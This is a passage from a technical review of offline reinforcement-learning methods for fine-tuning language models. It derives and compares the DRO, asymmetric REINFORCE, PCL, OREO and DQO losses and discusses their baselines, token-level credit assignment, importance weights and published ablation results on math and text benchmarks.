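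The same thing happens for any V from 0.397 upwards. Each of these values is the correct V* for some reward that C might have had, so choosing V amounts to guessing C's reward:

| V | Probability of C | Reward for C that would make this policy optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.397 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 0.523 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 0.597 | 0.181 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.453 | 1.82 |

These rows fit the data equally well, but the last one is optimal only if C is much better than anything in the dataset. Which row training reaches depends on how V is set during training. If A and B are equally common, each response has its own adjustable score, training starts from the reference, and V is the exact fitted value at every step, then C's score never changes and training ends in the third row. This is equivalent to assuming that C's reward is 0.5, the average of the observed rewards, which is a sensible guess. If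 V stays fixed at 1, the average residual is negative at first, and gradient descent raises C's score until training reaches the last row. If V stays fixed at 0, the average residual is always positive and C's probability falls towards zero.

A value that is too high moves probability onto unseen responses, and one that is too low moves it off them. The uniqueness theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the data cover every response the reference can produce. For a language model, C stands for almost every possible text.

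### Baselines below and above the mean reward

Arnal and colleagues study what happens when the developer deliberately sets the baseline V to the wrong value. Their algorithm, asymmetric REINFORCE, is nearly the simplest possible off-policy method. It updates the policy in the direction of (r − V) · ∇ log π, averaged over the data, with no KL penalty or importance weights. When rewards are 0 or 1, setting V = 0 amounts to supervised training on the successes alone, and setting V = 1 means learning only from failures.

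For a policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, Arnal and colleagues work out where this update ends up. The answer depends on whether V is below or above the mean reward in the data:

- If V is below the mean, the policy converges to the same limit wherever it starts. When V is below every reward, that limit gives each response a probability proportional to μ(y) · (r(y) − V). As V rises towards the mean, the limit drops more and more responses.
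- If V equals the mean, the policy usually collapses onto a single response, the one with the largest μ(y) · (r(y) − V).
- If V is above the mean, the limit depends on the starting policy and can have a lower average reward than the data.

The sum of μ(y) · (r(y) − V) over all responses is the mean reward minus V, and its sign explains the change. When the sum is positive, the function being maximised is concave in the scores and has one best policy. When the sum is negative, the function is convex, and gradient ascent moves towards one extreme or another.

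The response that survives a collapse may not be the best one. Suppose the mean reward is 0.5, and multiply each response's share of the data by its reward minus that mean. A response with reward 0.7 that makes up 30% of the data gets 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06, while a response with reward 1 that makes up 1% gets 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.005. The first response survives despite its lower reward because it is much more common.

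Arnal and colleagues also consider repeating the procedure, with each round's final policy supplying the data for the next. They prove that no round lowers the average reward if V is below the mean reward. Reaching the highest possible reward depends on V being low enough, because a response that disappears in an early round never comes back. A very low V prevents this loss but makes improvement slow.

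The first test used 100 options with random rewards between 0 and 1, and the behaviour policy's mean reward was about 0.54. In a single round, raising the baseline V improved the average reward up to a point, but no baseline achieved more than about 0.89, while the best option was worth 0.999. When V reached the mean, only one option survived. Over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 did worse than baselines of 0.5 or lower, so even a baseline slightly below the mean was too high.

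Their language-model experiments trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with rewards of 1 and −1. They sampled eight responses per prompt, replaced the behaviour policy with the current one every 250 steps, and set the baseline to the average reward of the eight responses plus a shift. As the shift approached zero from below, training accuracy improved, and test accuracy improved less strongly. Both collapsed at shifts of zero and above, and sooner for larger shifts. In a repeat with Llama 8B, all seven runs with no shift collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 gave more stable training. This is good evidence that the threshold matters in practice, at least for data from earlier versions of the same model. Data from an unrelated model, which DRO also allows, could behave differently.

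The advice to keep the baseline below the mean reward does not apply to DRO. When the data come from the reference policy, the correct value for DRO, V*, is at or above the mean reward, which is the range where asymmetric REINFORCE breaks down. In the two-response example, the mean is 0.5 and V* is 0.620. A baseline of 0.620 gives A a probability of exactly 0.731 with the squared log-ratio penalty, but would drive it to 1 without the penalty. Because the penalty replaces the abrupt failure at the mean reward with a gradual error, V = 1 in the earlier table reduces accuracy but doesn't cause a collapse.

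### Later work on shifted baselines

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works out what a shift does when rewards are 0 or 1. If a fraction p of the responses succeed and the shift is s, each success gets a weight of 1 − p − s and each failure gets −(p + s). On a prompt with 90% successes, a shift of −0.1 doubles the weight on each success from 0.1 to 0.2 and changes the weight on each failure from −0.9 to −0.8. The paper gives the recommended shift as 0.01, but Arnal and colleagues recommend about −0.1, and a positive shift would put training in the range where their runs collapsed.

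Lowering the baseline is close to taking smaller steps on failures. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) notes this relationship for binary rewards, although it compares the two as separate methods. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also treats good and bad responses differently, but uses modified importance weighting. It reports stable training without a KL penalty.

Even when the baseline is the group's average reward, so that rewards minus the baseline sum to zero, the good and bad responses' contributions to the loss may not cancel. *ASymPO* (2026) studies this problem in asynchronous training, where the model that generates the responses lags behind the model being trained. The current policy may give the good and bad responses very different log-probabilities, and the resulting imbalance in the loss makes training unstable.

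Cao and colleagues connect the shift to the missing-response problem. They add a KL term to asymmetric REINFORCE and estimate the fitted value by averaging r − τℓ over several responses to the same prompt. Lowering this baseline by a constant adds that constant times the supervised fine-tuning gradient on the data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) had already described the version without a KL term as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that imitates an older policy.

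Cao and colleagues show that the imitation term also provides pessimism, the standard remedy for incomplete data in offline reinforcement learning. A pessimistic method treats options with little data as bad. In the three-response example, a baseline that always stays slightly below the fitted value keeps the average residual positive, so every update lowers the score of C until its probability reaches zero, even if C is the best response.

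Both versions have proven guarantees. Without the shift, the learned policy's shortfall on the objective shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, but only if the data cover every policy the model could represent. The three-response example fails this condition because the model can represent a policy that favours C, but the data contain no information about C. With the shift, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, and the gap again shrinks as 1/√n. This requires much less coverage. The theorem assumes that the log-ratios are bounded and that the set of available policies is closed under a kind of geometric averaging. It applies to the exact minimiser of the loss, which a real training run may not find.

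The shift in the theorem is (m − 1)/(2m√n), where m is the number of responses per prompt. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses each, the shift is about 0.004, far smaller than the 0.1 that Arnal and colleagues used. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Arnal and colleagues had no KL term and needed a margin against collapse. But a network that predicts V from the prompt alone can easily be wrong by more than 0.004 in either direction, so a shift of this size would not reliably keep V below the fitted value.

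## How is the condition applied token by token?

DRO-V has one value per prompt and one residual per response, so each update pushes the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response in the same direction. One bad line can ruin a 300-token solution to a mathematics problem, but the residual doesn't show which line it was. Token-level methods apply the optimality condition at every token and learn a value for every partial response. The two main ones for language models are Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), from *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and Offline REasoning Optimization (OREO), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024).

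### The soft Bellman equation

Let the state s_t be the prompt followed by the first t tokens of the response, and let the action a_t be the next token. Appending a_t to s_t gives s_{t+1}. The initial state s_0 is the prompt, and the final state s_T is the prompt followed by the full response of T tokens. Each token has a reward r_t. When a user or a checker scores only the whole response, r_t is zero for every token except the last.

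Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio of a single token, log[π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)]. The log-ratio of the whole response is the sum of the ℓ_t.

Let V*(s_t) be the best score that any policy can achieve from s_t onwards, where the score is the expected remaining reward minus τ times the expected sum of the remaining log-ratios. A finished response has no remaining reward or log-ratios, so V*(s_T) = 0.

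A token brings its own reward and leads to a state whose best achievable score is V*(s_{t+1}). Choosing the next token is therefore the problem already solved for whole responses, with tokens in place of responses and r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) in place of the reward. The same derivation gives

V*(s_t) = τ log Σ_a π_ref(a|s_t) · exp([r(s_t,a) + V*(s_{t+1})]/τ)

π*(a_t|s_t) = π_ref(a_t|s_t) · exp([r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)]/τ)

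The sum now has one term per vocabulary item instead of one per possible text, but each term contains another unknown value. Taking the logarithm of the second line and rearranging gives the soft Bellman equation:

V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1}) = r_t − τ log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)]

For every token before the last, r_t is zero, so the equation sets τ times the token's log-ratio equal to the change in value that the token causes. A token that raises the value by 0.1 should gain 0.1/τ in log-probability relative to the reference policy.

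To recover the whole-response condition, write the equation for each token from 0 to T − 1 and add them up. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

V*(s_0) − V*(s_T) = r(x,y) − τ log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Since V*(s_T) = 0 and s_0 is the prompt, this is the condition behind DRO. Adding up only the equations from token t onwards gives a version for partial responses:

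V*(s_t) = R_t − τ · (sum over i ≥ t of log[π*(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i)])

where R_t is the reward still to come. Subtracting this equation for s_{t+1} from the one for s_t gives back the one-token form, so the two forms carry the same information.

Conversely, if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for every state and every token, they are π* and V*. When responses have a maximum length, we can prove this by working backwards from the last token. The next value there is 0, so the uniqueness argument for whole responses applies with tokens in place of responses. This determines the value before that token, so we can repeat the argument one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt. The proof needs V(s_T) = 0 because adding the same constant to every value, including the final one, would leave the differences between values unchanged, and the equation would still hold.

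### A two-step example

Suppose a solution has two steps. The reference policy picks each of two possible first steps with probability 0.5. It reaches a correct answer 80% of the time after the better first step and 20% after the worse one. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and τ = 1.

Working backwards, the values are

V*(better first step) = log(0.8 · e + 0.2) = 0.865

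V*(worse first step) = log(0.2 · e + 0.8) = 0.295

V*(prompt) = log(0.5 · e^0.865 + 0.5 · e^0.295) = 0.620

The better first step raises the value by 0.865 − 0.620 = 0.245, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5 · e^0.245 = 0.639. The log-ratios of all four possible responses are:

| Response | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better start, correct | 0.245 | 0.135 | 0.380 |
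| Better start, wrong | 0.245 | −0.865 | −0.620 |
| Worse start, correct | −0.325 | 0.705 | 0.380 |
| Worse start, wrong | −0.325 | −0.295 | −0.620 |

The totals are the same as in the earlier two-response example because the reference policy again succeeds half the time. The whole-response condition constrains only these totals, while the soft Bellman equation also determines how each total is divided between the steps. In the second row, the first step gets credit for being a good start, and the failure is attributed entirely to the second. In the third row, the second step gets most of the credit because it led to success after a poor start.

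The probabilities at each step must sum to one, so the four totals together allow only the policy in the table. DRO would also reach that policy if the data contained every response. Wang and colleagues argue that a condition on the whole response loses token-level credit assignment, which is too strong as a claim about the optimum. The token-level form can still change how efficiently a method learns from limited data.

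### Path Consistency Learning

OREO builds on Path Consistency Learning (PCL), an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) developed PCL in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* for an objective with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. Their equation therefore has log π where OREO's has the log-ratio, and it also discounts later rewards.

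They observed that the equation holds for every action in every state, including actions that the optimal policy would seldom take. It is therefore possible to add it up along any sequence of actions, whoever chose them. For a stretch of d actions, in the notation used here and without discounting, PCL computes the inconsistency

C = −V(s_t) + V(s_{t+d}) + (sum over the d actions of r_i − τℓ_i)

and adjusts both the policy and the value function to reduce ½C². A stretch of one action gives the one-token residual, and a stretch covering the whole response gives the DRO residual.

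Ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, has trouble with stretches of recorded actions because the rewards after a mistake understate what the best policy would have earned. In PCL, the log-probability terms correct for this. In the two-step example, a response that starts badly and ends wrong earns 0 and has a log-ratio of −0.620. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives 0.620, the correct value of the prompt. The correct response after a good start earns 1 and has a log-ratio of 0.380, which gives the same value.

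Nachum and colleagues tested PCL on a tree of 20 successive binary choices and on small symbolic tasks such as copying, reversing and adding strings of digits. The agent learned from its new attempts and from a store of old ones. On the simpler tasks, PCL did about as well as A3C, a standard method that trains a policy and a value function on fresh data, and on the harder ones it did clearly better. It also beat a Q-learning method on every task. Adding ten expert demonstrations to the store considerably improved the results on the hardest tasks, without any correction for where the demonstrations came from. This supports the claim that the equation can be applied to data from other sources, but these were not offline experiments, because the agent kept collecting its own data.

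The version with a KL penalty is Trust-PCL, whose loss for a complete response is the DRO loss. In *Trust-PCL*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) used a delayed copy of the current policy as the reference, so the penalty limited how fast the policy moved. With a fixed reference, the penalty limits the policy's total distance from it. In their simulated robot tasks, the policy network could output only bell-shaped distributions, which can't satisfy the equation for every action. They found it crucial to replace the squared loss with one that grows only linearly for large errors. A language model's softmax, by contrast, can in principle represent any distribution over the next token.

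No real training run reaches zero inconsistency. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) points out that the original PCL theory did not cover nonzero inconsistency, and proves that if the inconsistency is small, the shortfall on the objective is also small.

For text generation, the one-token residuals give a bound on how far the policy's score falls below the best policy's. Suppose the residual is at most ε in size for every state and token. Adding up the residuals along a response of at most T tokens shows that r − τℓ is within Tε of V(x). The policy's score is the average of r − τℓ over its own responses, so it is at least V(x) − Tε. The best policy's score is the average of r − τℓ over the best policy's responses, minus τ · KL(π* ‖ π), so it is at most V(x) + Tε. The shortfall is therefore at most 2Tε. With 500 tokens and ε = 0.001, this bound is 1,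 the entire range of a reward between 0 and 1. The bound also requires the residuals to be small on text that doesn't appear in the dataset.

Wang and colleagues also train agents in a simulated household, where the next state includes the environment's reply. If the replies are random, the condition holds only on average. Nachum and colleagues warn that squaring the error from a single sampled outcome then biases the loss, because the averaging should happen before the squaring. Ji and colleagues suggest handling random transitions by sampling, which does not by itself remove this bias.

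### How the length of the stretch affects credit

The choice of how many tokens to add up determines what a single response can teach. At the start of training in the two-step example, the policy equals the reference and the fitted values are plain success rates: 0.5 for the prompt, 0.8 after the better first step and 0.2 after the worse one, if the data come from the reference. Take a response that starts with the better step and then goes wrong. The numbers that multiply the gradient of each step's log-probability are:

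| Method | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| One residual for the whole response | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| One step at a time | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| From each step to the end | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The second row comes closest to the intuitive idea of credit assignment. Although the response failed, the first step gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 because that step led to a promising position. This depends on whether the value network has already learned that the position is promising. Using the network's estimate for a later state in this way is called bootstrapping, and any error in that estimate directly affects the policy update.

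OREO uses the last row, and so does DQO in its best-performing setting. The first step gets −0.5 here because the response fails. Of all responses with the same start, 80% succeed and give that step 0.5, while 20% fail and give it −0.5, so it averages 0.3. This is the same average as with bootstrapping, but estimating it takes several responses.

If the data come from the reference, the whole-response update in the first row and the update in the last row agree on average at the start of training, apart from an overall scale. The data are then equivalent to samples from the policy, so a baseline that depends only on the text so far doesn't change the average update. The two updates diverge as the policy moves away from the data, because an error in the baseline then changes the average direction at each token, for the reason given earlier for whole responses. A separate value for each partial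 response can reduce that error.

### OREO

OREO trains the language model and a separate value network V(s_t), whose input is the prompt and the partial response. For each recorded response, the value loss is

L_V = (1/T) · Σ_t (V(s_t) − R_t + τ · Σ_{i≥t} ℓ_i)²

The target for each partial response is the reward still to come, R_t, minus τ times the sum of the remaining log-ratios. The target doesn't use the value network's output, so there is no bootstrapping. If the only reward comes at the end, R_t is the final reward for every t, and the targets along a response differ only in how many log-ratios remain.

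The policy loss contains the same residual, treated differently in one place:

L_π = (1/T) · Σ_t (V(s_t) − R_t + τℓ_t + sg[τ · Σ_{i>t} ℓ_i])² + α · L_reg

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which means the training code computes the quantity in the brackets but treats it as a constant when it differentiates the loss. Without the stop-gradient, the last token's log-ratio would contribute to the gradient of all T terms in the sum, while the first token's would contribute to only one. In a 500-token response, the sum of 500 residuals would multiply the gradient of the last token's log-probability. With the stop-gradient, only each token's own residual multiplies its gradient, so the updates are of comparable scale across tokens. The stop-gradient does not change the exact solution, where every residual is zero.

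The added term L_reg shifts the minimum of the combined loss slightly away from π*. L_reg is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, averaged over the positions in the recorded response. Wang and colleagues include it to stabilise training. At π* the squared terms have zero gradient, but reducing the KL term still moves the policy towards the reference.

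The effect of the KL term depends on the data. For single-token responses sampled from the current policy, differentiating the loss shows that the term has the same effect as raising the regularisation strength from τ to τ + α/(2τ). With the published settings, τ = 0.03 and α = 0.01, this raises the strength to about 0.20. In the two-response example with fixed data, half A and half B, the term makes almost no difference at the same settings, because the gradient of the KL divergence nearly vanishes once the policy almost always answers with A. The extra term can therefore affect comparisons of τ across methods.

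Wang and colleagues also define two variants. In step-level OREO, an action is a reasoning step, which they delimit with line breaks or full stops, and the step's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. In response-level OREO, the policy loss keeps only the term for the prompt. This loss is the DRO policy loss, up to a factor of two, plus the KL term.

**Memorisation by the value network.** DRO keeps the response out of the value network's input, but a token-level value network needs the response so far. Near the end of a solution, this is harmless and even useful. Once the model has written a wrong final answer, the value should be close to zero, and the words that follow should not be penalised for the error.

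Many responses may share a prompt, but after a few dozen tokens most partial responses are unique in the dataset. A value network that memorised the recorded reward for each one would make nearly all the residuals zero, except those at the first few tokens, so the policy would learn little from the later tokens. As with single-record prompts in DRO, the method relies on the value network giving similar values to similar text.

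Ji and colleagues show a training-set response to a word problem about baseball cards. DQO's value network gave it between 0.60 and 0.80 over the first four segments, and 0.10 at the segment with the first mistake. A network that had memorised the failure would have given low values from the beginning. The values were not reliable throughout. Two segments after the mistake, the value rose back to 0.47, even though the solution could no longer be corrected.

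Wang and colleagues compare the value network with the policy's log-ratios. If the soft Bellman equation held exactly, τ times the log-ratio of a reasoning step would equal the change in value across it. In one example, a wrong arithmetic step lowered the value from 0.816 to 0.385, but τ times the policy's log-ratio for that step was much smaller. They suggest that the policy is less expressive because it derives all the next-token probabilities from one internal vector, whereas the value network can process the text including the new step.

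A simpler possible explanation is that a short fine-tuning run did not change the policy enough. At τ = 0.03, a drop of 0.431 in value requires a log-ratio of −14.4, which means making the step about 1.7 million times less likely than under the reference. Both the baseball-card response and this comparison are hand-picked, so they illustrate what the value network can learn but not how often it does.

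After training, the value network can also help choose the model's next step. In OREO's version of beam search, the model extends each of B partial solutions with B possible next steps, then keeps the B candidates with the highest values out of the resulting B². For household tasks, where the model can't predict how the environment will respond, it samples several actions and takes the one with the highest value.

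### DQO

DQO arrives at the same residual from a different starting point, the soft actor-critic algorithm. Soft actor-critic trains three functions: a policy, a value function V(s), and a Q-function Q(s,a), which estimates the value of choosing action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Ji and colleagues fold the reference policy into the reward, writing r̄_t for r_t + τ log π_ref(a_t|s_t). The loss for the value function is then the average of

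(V(s_t) − Q(s_t,a_t) + τ log π(a_t|s_t))²

and the loss for the Q-function is the average of

(Q(s_t,a_t) − r̄_t − V(s_{t+1}))²

At the optimum, Q has two exact expressions. By definition it equals r̄_t + V(s_{t+1}), and by the formula for the best policy it equals τ log π(a_t|s_t) + V(s_t). DQO substitutes the first expression into the value loss and the second into the Q-function loss. Q disappears, and both losses become

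(V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) − r_t + τℓ_t)²

Gradient descent reduces the squared one-token residual by adjusting the value network in one loss and the language model in the other. The language model's log-probabilities take the place of the Q-function, which gives the method its name.

If the whole response is a single action, there is only one step, and the value after it is 0. The residual becomes V(x) − r(x,y) + τ times the response's log-ratio, which is the DRO residual of Richemond and colleagues with its sign reversed. Ji and colleagues therefore describe DRO as a special case of their framework.

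**Longer returns.** In the one-token form, the value network's target for s_t includes its own estimate for s_{t+1}. If the reward comes only at the end, then at first only the target for the last partial response contains any of it. The information has to work its way back one token at a time, which is slow for a long solution and passes on errors from every later estimate. Ji and colleagues therefore use targets that extend further ahead. The n-step return adds up n tokens before it relies on the value network:

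G⁽ⁿ⁾(s_t) = V(s_{t+n}) + (sum over the next n tokens of r_i − τℓ_i)

The λ-return is a weighted average of these, with a setting λ between 0 and 1. In its standard form, with N = T − t tokens left, it is

G^λ(s_t) = (1 − λ) · Σ_{n=1}^{N−1} λⁿ⁻¹ · G⁽ⁿ⁾(s_t) + λᴺ⁻¹ · G⁽ᴺ⁾(s_t)

The weights add up to one. At λ = 0 all the weight is on the one-step return, and at λ = 1 it is all on the full return, which contains the actual reward and no value estimate. A λ slightly below 1 can weight the returns very differently from λ = 1. At λ = 0.95 the average extends roughly 20 tokens ahead, and with 500 tokens left, the weight on the full return is less than one in a hundred billion.

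Ji and colleagues' formula differs from the standard one in two ways. For λ below 1, it omits the remaining weight on the last return, so the weights add up to only 1 − λᴺ, which shrinks the target. With ten tokens left and λ = 0.95, the sum is 0.40. The indices also stop one token early, so, read literally, the formula never includes the last token's reward in the value network's targets. This second difference is almost certainly just an error in the notation, since the method could not otherwise have learned from final rewards. If the code also omits the remaining weight, their comparison between λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 would partly measure the shrinkage.

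With these returns, the two losses become

value loss: (V(s_t) − G^λ(s_t))²

policy loss: (V(s_t) + τℓ_t − r_t − G^λ(s_{t+1}))²

with no gradient passing through G^λ in either.

**Importance weights.** Ji and colleagues multiply both losses by a weight for each response,

w = min(π(y|x)/μ(y|x), e)

where e is 2.718, and the behaviour policy μ is the reference policy, because their data come from the starting model. The weight counts as a constant during differentiation. They add it because soft actor-critic defines the value of a state as an average over actions from the current policy, and the recorded actions came from an older one.

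The DRO theorem shows that the exact solution needs no such correction, since residuals of zero stay zero under any positive weights. The weights matter when the networks can't bring every residual to zero, because they determine which errors count most. A 500-token response reaches the cap of e if each token becomes just 0.2% more likely. There is no corresponding floor, so the same response gets a weight of about 0.007 if each token becomes 1% less likely.

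The weights remove a weakness of the DRO loss described earlier, in which responses that have become very unlikely under the policy keep contributing large squared log-ratios. But training makes failed responses less likely, so their weights shrink too, and some of what the policy could still learn from them may be lost.

### When OREO and DQO coincide

At λ = 1, the return from s_{t+1} is the remaining reward minus τ times the remaining log-ratios. Putting this into DQO's policy loss gives

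(V(s_t) − R_t + τℓ_t + τ · Σ_{i>t} ℓ_i)²

where no gradient passes through the last sum. This is OREO's policy loss without the KL term, and the value losses match in the same way. The two methods are therefore identical, apart from how they average over tokens, when DQO uses λ = 1 and no importance weights and OREO sets α = 0.

Wang and colleagues describe the overlap differently, but their description does not match the losses in their paper. They say the methods are equivalent when DQO drops the λ-return and importance sampling and OREO drops the KL term and the stop-gradient. Without the λ-return, however, DQO's residual covers one token and bootstraps from the next value, while OREO's covers all the remaining tokens. OREO must also keep its stop-gradient for the losses to match, because DQO passes no gradient through its return.

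Ji and colleagues got their best results at λ = 1. The version of DQO they recommend therefore differs from OREO mainly in that it reweights responses by how likely they are under the current policy and doesn't have OREO's direct KL penalty at each token.

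## Which design choices matter?

The choices between separate and shared networks, long and short returns, weighted and unweighted data, and tokens and whole responses matter because training stops long before every residual reaches zero. They make little difference to the ideal solution, where every residual is zero. Ji and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use τ = 0.03 for tasks where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. At that setting, reaching the optimal policy requires multiplying the odds of a correct response over a wrong one by e^(1/0.03), or about 3 × 10¹⁴. A few passes over the data at a low learning rate will not achieve this, so large residuals remain, and the design of the loss determines which ones training reduces.

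### Separate networks and a value for each prompt

Richemond and colleagues ran their ablations on T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters. They used another language model, PaLM 2, to compare the trained model's responses with the starting model's, and measured success by the win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model won. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and reported the one with the highest win rate.

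One ablation varied two choices at once, in runs of 10,000 steps instead of the usual 40,000. The policy and the value function either had separate networks or shared one, in which case the policy's logits (the scores that go into the softmax) also served as value outputs. And V was either free to vary within a batch or a single number for the whole batch:

| | Separate networks | Shared network |
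|---|---|---|
| Several values per batch | 76.6% | 55.5% |
| One value per batch | 72.1% | 57.6% |

Separating the networks made the larger difference. With several values per batch, the two-network version also beat the shared version directly, in 74.7% of comparisons. This is probably because, when the logits have to encode the value, every correction to the value also disturbs the response probabilities. That would explain why allowing several values helped with two networks but slightly hurt with one, since the shared parameters then have to encode a more detailed value function. The experiment doesn't rule out every form of sharing. A common design, which gives the value its own output layer on top of a shared network, might cause less interference.

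The bottom row is relevant to Richemond and colleagues' bound for a wrong value, which implies that a constant V does no harm if all prompts have the same optimal value. With separate networks, using a constant lowered the score by 4.5 points, and the version with several values won 54.9% of direct comparisons against it. So varying the value between prompts helped, but most of the improvement over the starting model did not depend on it. Richemond and colleagues describe the "several values" version inconsistently, once as a value per token and elsewhere as multiple values across the batch. If they used a value per token, some of the 4.5-point difference may come from varying the value within each response.

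### Learning rates

Richemond and colleagues tested how much the value network's lag behind the policy matters by varying the learning rate from its default of 10⁻⁴, first for both networks together and then for the value network alone:

| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed for both networks | 73.7% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| Changed for the value network only | 76.8% | 78.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% |

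The faster the value network learned, the better the results, as the theory predicts, but the effect is small. Learning ten times more slowly lowered results by 2.1 points, and learning five times faster raised them by 0.2. In Richemond and colleagues' main comparisons, the standard deviation across five sets of 1,000 test prompts was between 0.7 and 1.0 points. This excludes variation between training runs, so the gain of 0.2 is too small to be meaningful and even the loss of 2.1 is not certain.

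Richemond and colleagues found that the value's learning rate had little effect, and they infer that rescaling the policy update by 1/τ is all the more important. The sweep can't show this, because it used the default τ = 1, where the rescaling does nothing.

The token-level methods also use a higher learning rate for the value function than for the policy. Ji and colleagues considered rates of up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and at least 10⁻⁶ for the value function. In OREO, Wang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the policy and 10⁻⁴ for the value network.

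### Regularisation strength

Changing τ had a larger effect. DRO-V won 70.5% of comparisons at τ = 0.1, 78.9% at τ = 1 and 76.6% at τ = 5. The rewards have a variance of 1, so a response whose reward is one standard deviation above the value should become about 22,000 times as likely at τ = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at τ = 1 and 1.2 times as likely at τ = 5.

The trained model won 76.6% of comparisons at τ = 5, which is surprisingly high. As a rough calculation, if the reference policy's rewards on each prompt follow a bell curve with variance 1, and the judge always prefers the response with the higher reward, the exact optimal policy would win 76% of comparisons at τ = 1 but only 56% at τ = 5. The trained model was therefore probably far from the optimum for τ = 5. One possible explanation is that training partly imitated the dataset, whose responses came from several other models and were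 probably better than T5-Large's own. A penalty that was too weak, as in the printed pseudocode, could also have raised the win rate.

The best τ does not carry over between tasks. Ji and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1 on mathematics problems and chose 0.03 for both DQO and their implementation of DRO. In one of their datasets, 31% of the responses were correct, so the reward had a standard deviation of 0.46. Relative to this spread, their regularisation was about 15 times weaker than the best setting for DRO-V. This may be because it makes sense to optimise harder against a checker that compares final answers than against noisy quality scores, but neither paper tests this explanation.

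### Bootstrapping

Ji and colleagues ran their ablations on Google's gemma-1.1-it-7B. They trained it on 20 of its own responses to each training problem in GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The tables below give the percentage of test problems solved with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token, and with random sampling.

The first ablation varied λ, which controls how much the training targets rely on the value network's own later estimates:

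| | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | MATH, greedy | MATH, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.65 | 37.89 | 17.04 | 16.14 |
| DQO, λ = 0.95 | 60.20 | 59.21 | 22.60 | 22.26 |
| DQO, λ = 1 | 64.51 | 64.00 | 24.90 | 24.84 |

They report that performance fell quickly as λ decreased, and they picked 0.95 for the comparison. Even this small reduction from 1 leaves almost no weight on the actual reward for early tokens, so errors in the value estimates enter the targets of both networks.

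The test sets are large enough to make the drop credible. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and about 0.6 points on the 5,000 MATH problems. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because Ji and colleagues' printed formula for λ below 1 also shrinks the targets.

The targets that work in practice are full returns rather than one-step estimates. With bootstrapping at λ = 0.95, DQO did worse than DRO, which scored 62.92 on GSM8K and 24.56 on MATH with greedy decoding. A token-level value function is therefore a poor source of targets while it is still inaccurate.

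### Importance weights

Ji and colleagues removed DQO's capped importance weights from the policy loss, the value loss or both:

| Policy loss | Value loss | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | MATH, greedy | MATH, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Unweighted | 58.68 | 60.20 | 21.96 | 22.68 |
| Unweighted | Weighted | 56.03 | 56.48 | 20.82 | 20.94 |
| Weighted | Unweighted | 63.53 | 64.06 | 22.28 | 23.18 |
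| Weighted | Weighted | 64.51 | 64.00 | 24.90 | 24.84 |

Using both weights instead of neither added 5.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH with greedy decoding. This is consistent with the DRO theorem because the weights are irrelevant only where every residual is zero.

The weights on different prompts matter when the model can't remove every residual. Suppose there are two prompts, each with two equally common responses, and τ = 1. The rewards differ by 1 on the first prompt and are equal on the second, so the best differences in log-ratio between the responses are 1 and 0. If the model has too little capacity to treat the prompts differently, it must use the same difference z for both. With V refitted for each prompt, the loss is then proportional to (1 − z)² + z², which is smallest at z = 0.5. Tripling the weight on the first prompt moves the minimum to 0.75. A model that could choose z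 separately for each prompt would reach 1 and 0 whatever the weights. The weights also matter if training stops early, because they determine which residuals shrink fastest.

The weights on the policy loss also help protect the policy from errors in V. Without the cap, they would make the average policy update the same as if the current policy had written the responses, so an error in V would only add noise. The cap weakens this protection, but the protection may still explain why, on GSM8K, weighting the policy loss matters much more than weighting the value loss.

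Weighting only the value loss gave the worst results, and the reason is less obvious. Training makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely, so the weights pull the fitted value towards the correct responses' targets. This value is too high for an unweighted policy loss, and an overestimate pushes the policy away from the recorded responses. Weighting only the policy loss leaves the value too low, which adds some imitation of the recorded responses and is usually less harmful. This explanation fits the table, but Ji and colleagues did not test it.

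Training on individual tokens did not help by itself on this model. Without weights (the first row), DQO scored 58.68 on GSM8K and 21.96 on MATH, well below the 62.92 and 24.56 of DRO, which also has no weights but learns from whole responses. DQO's advantage over DRO therefore depended on the weights.

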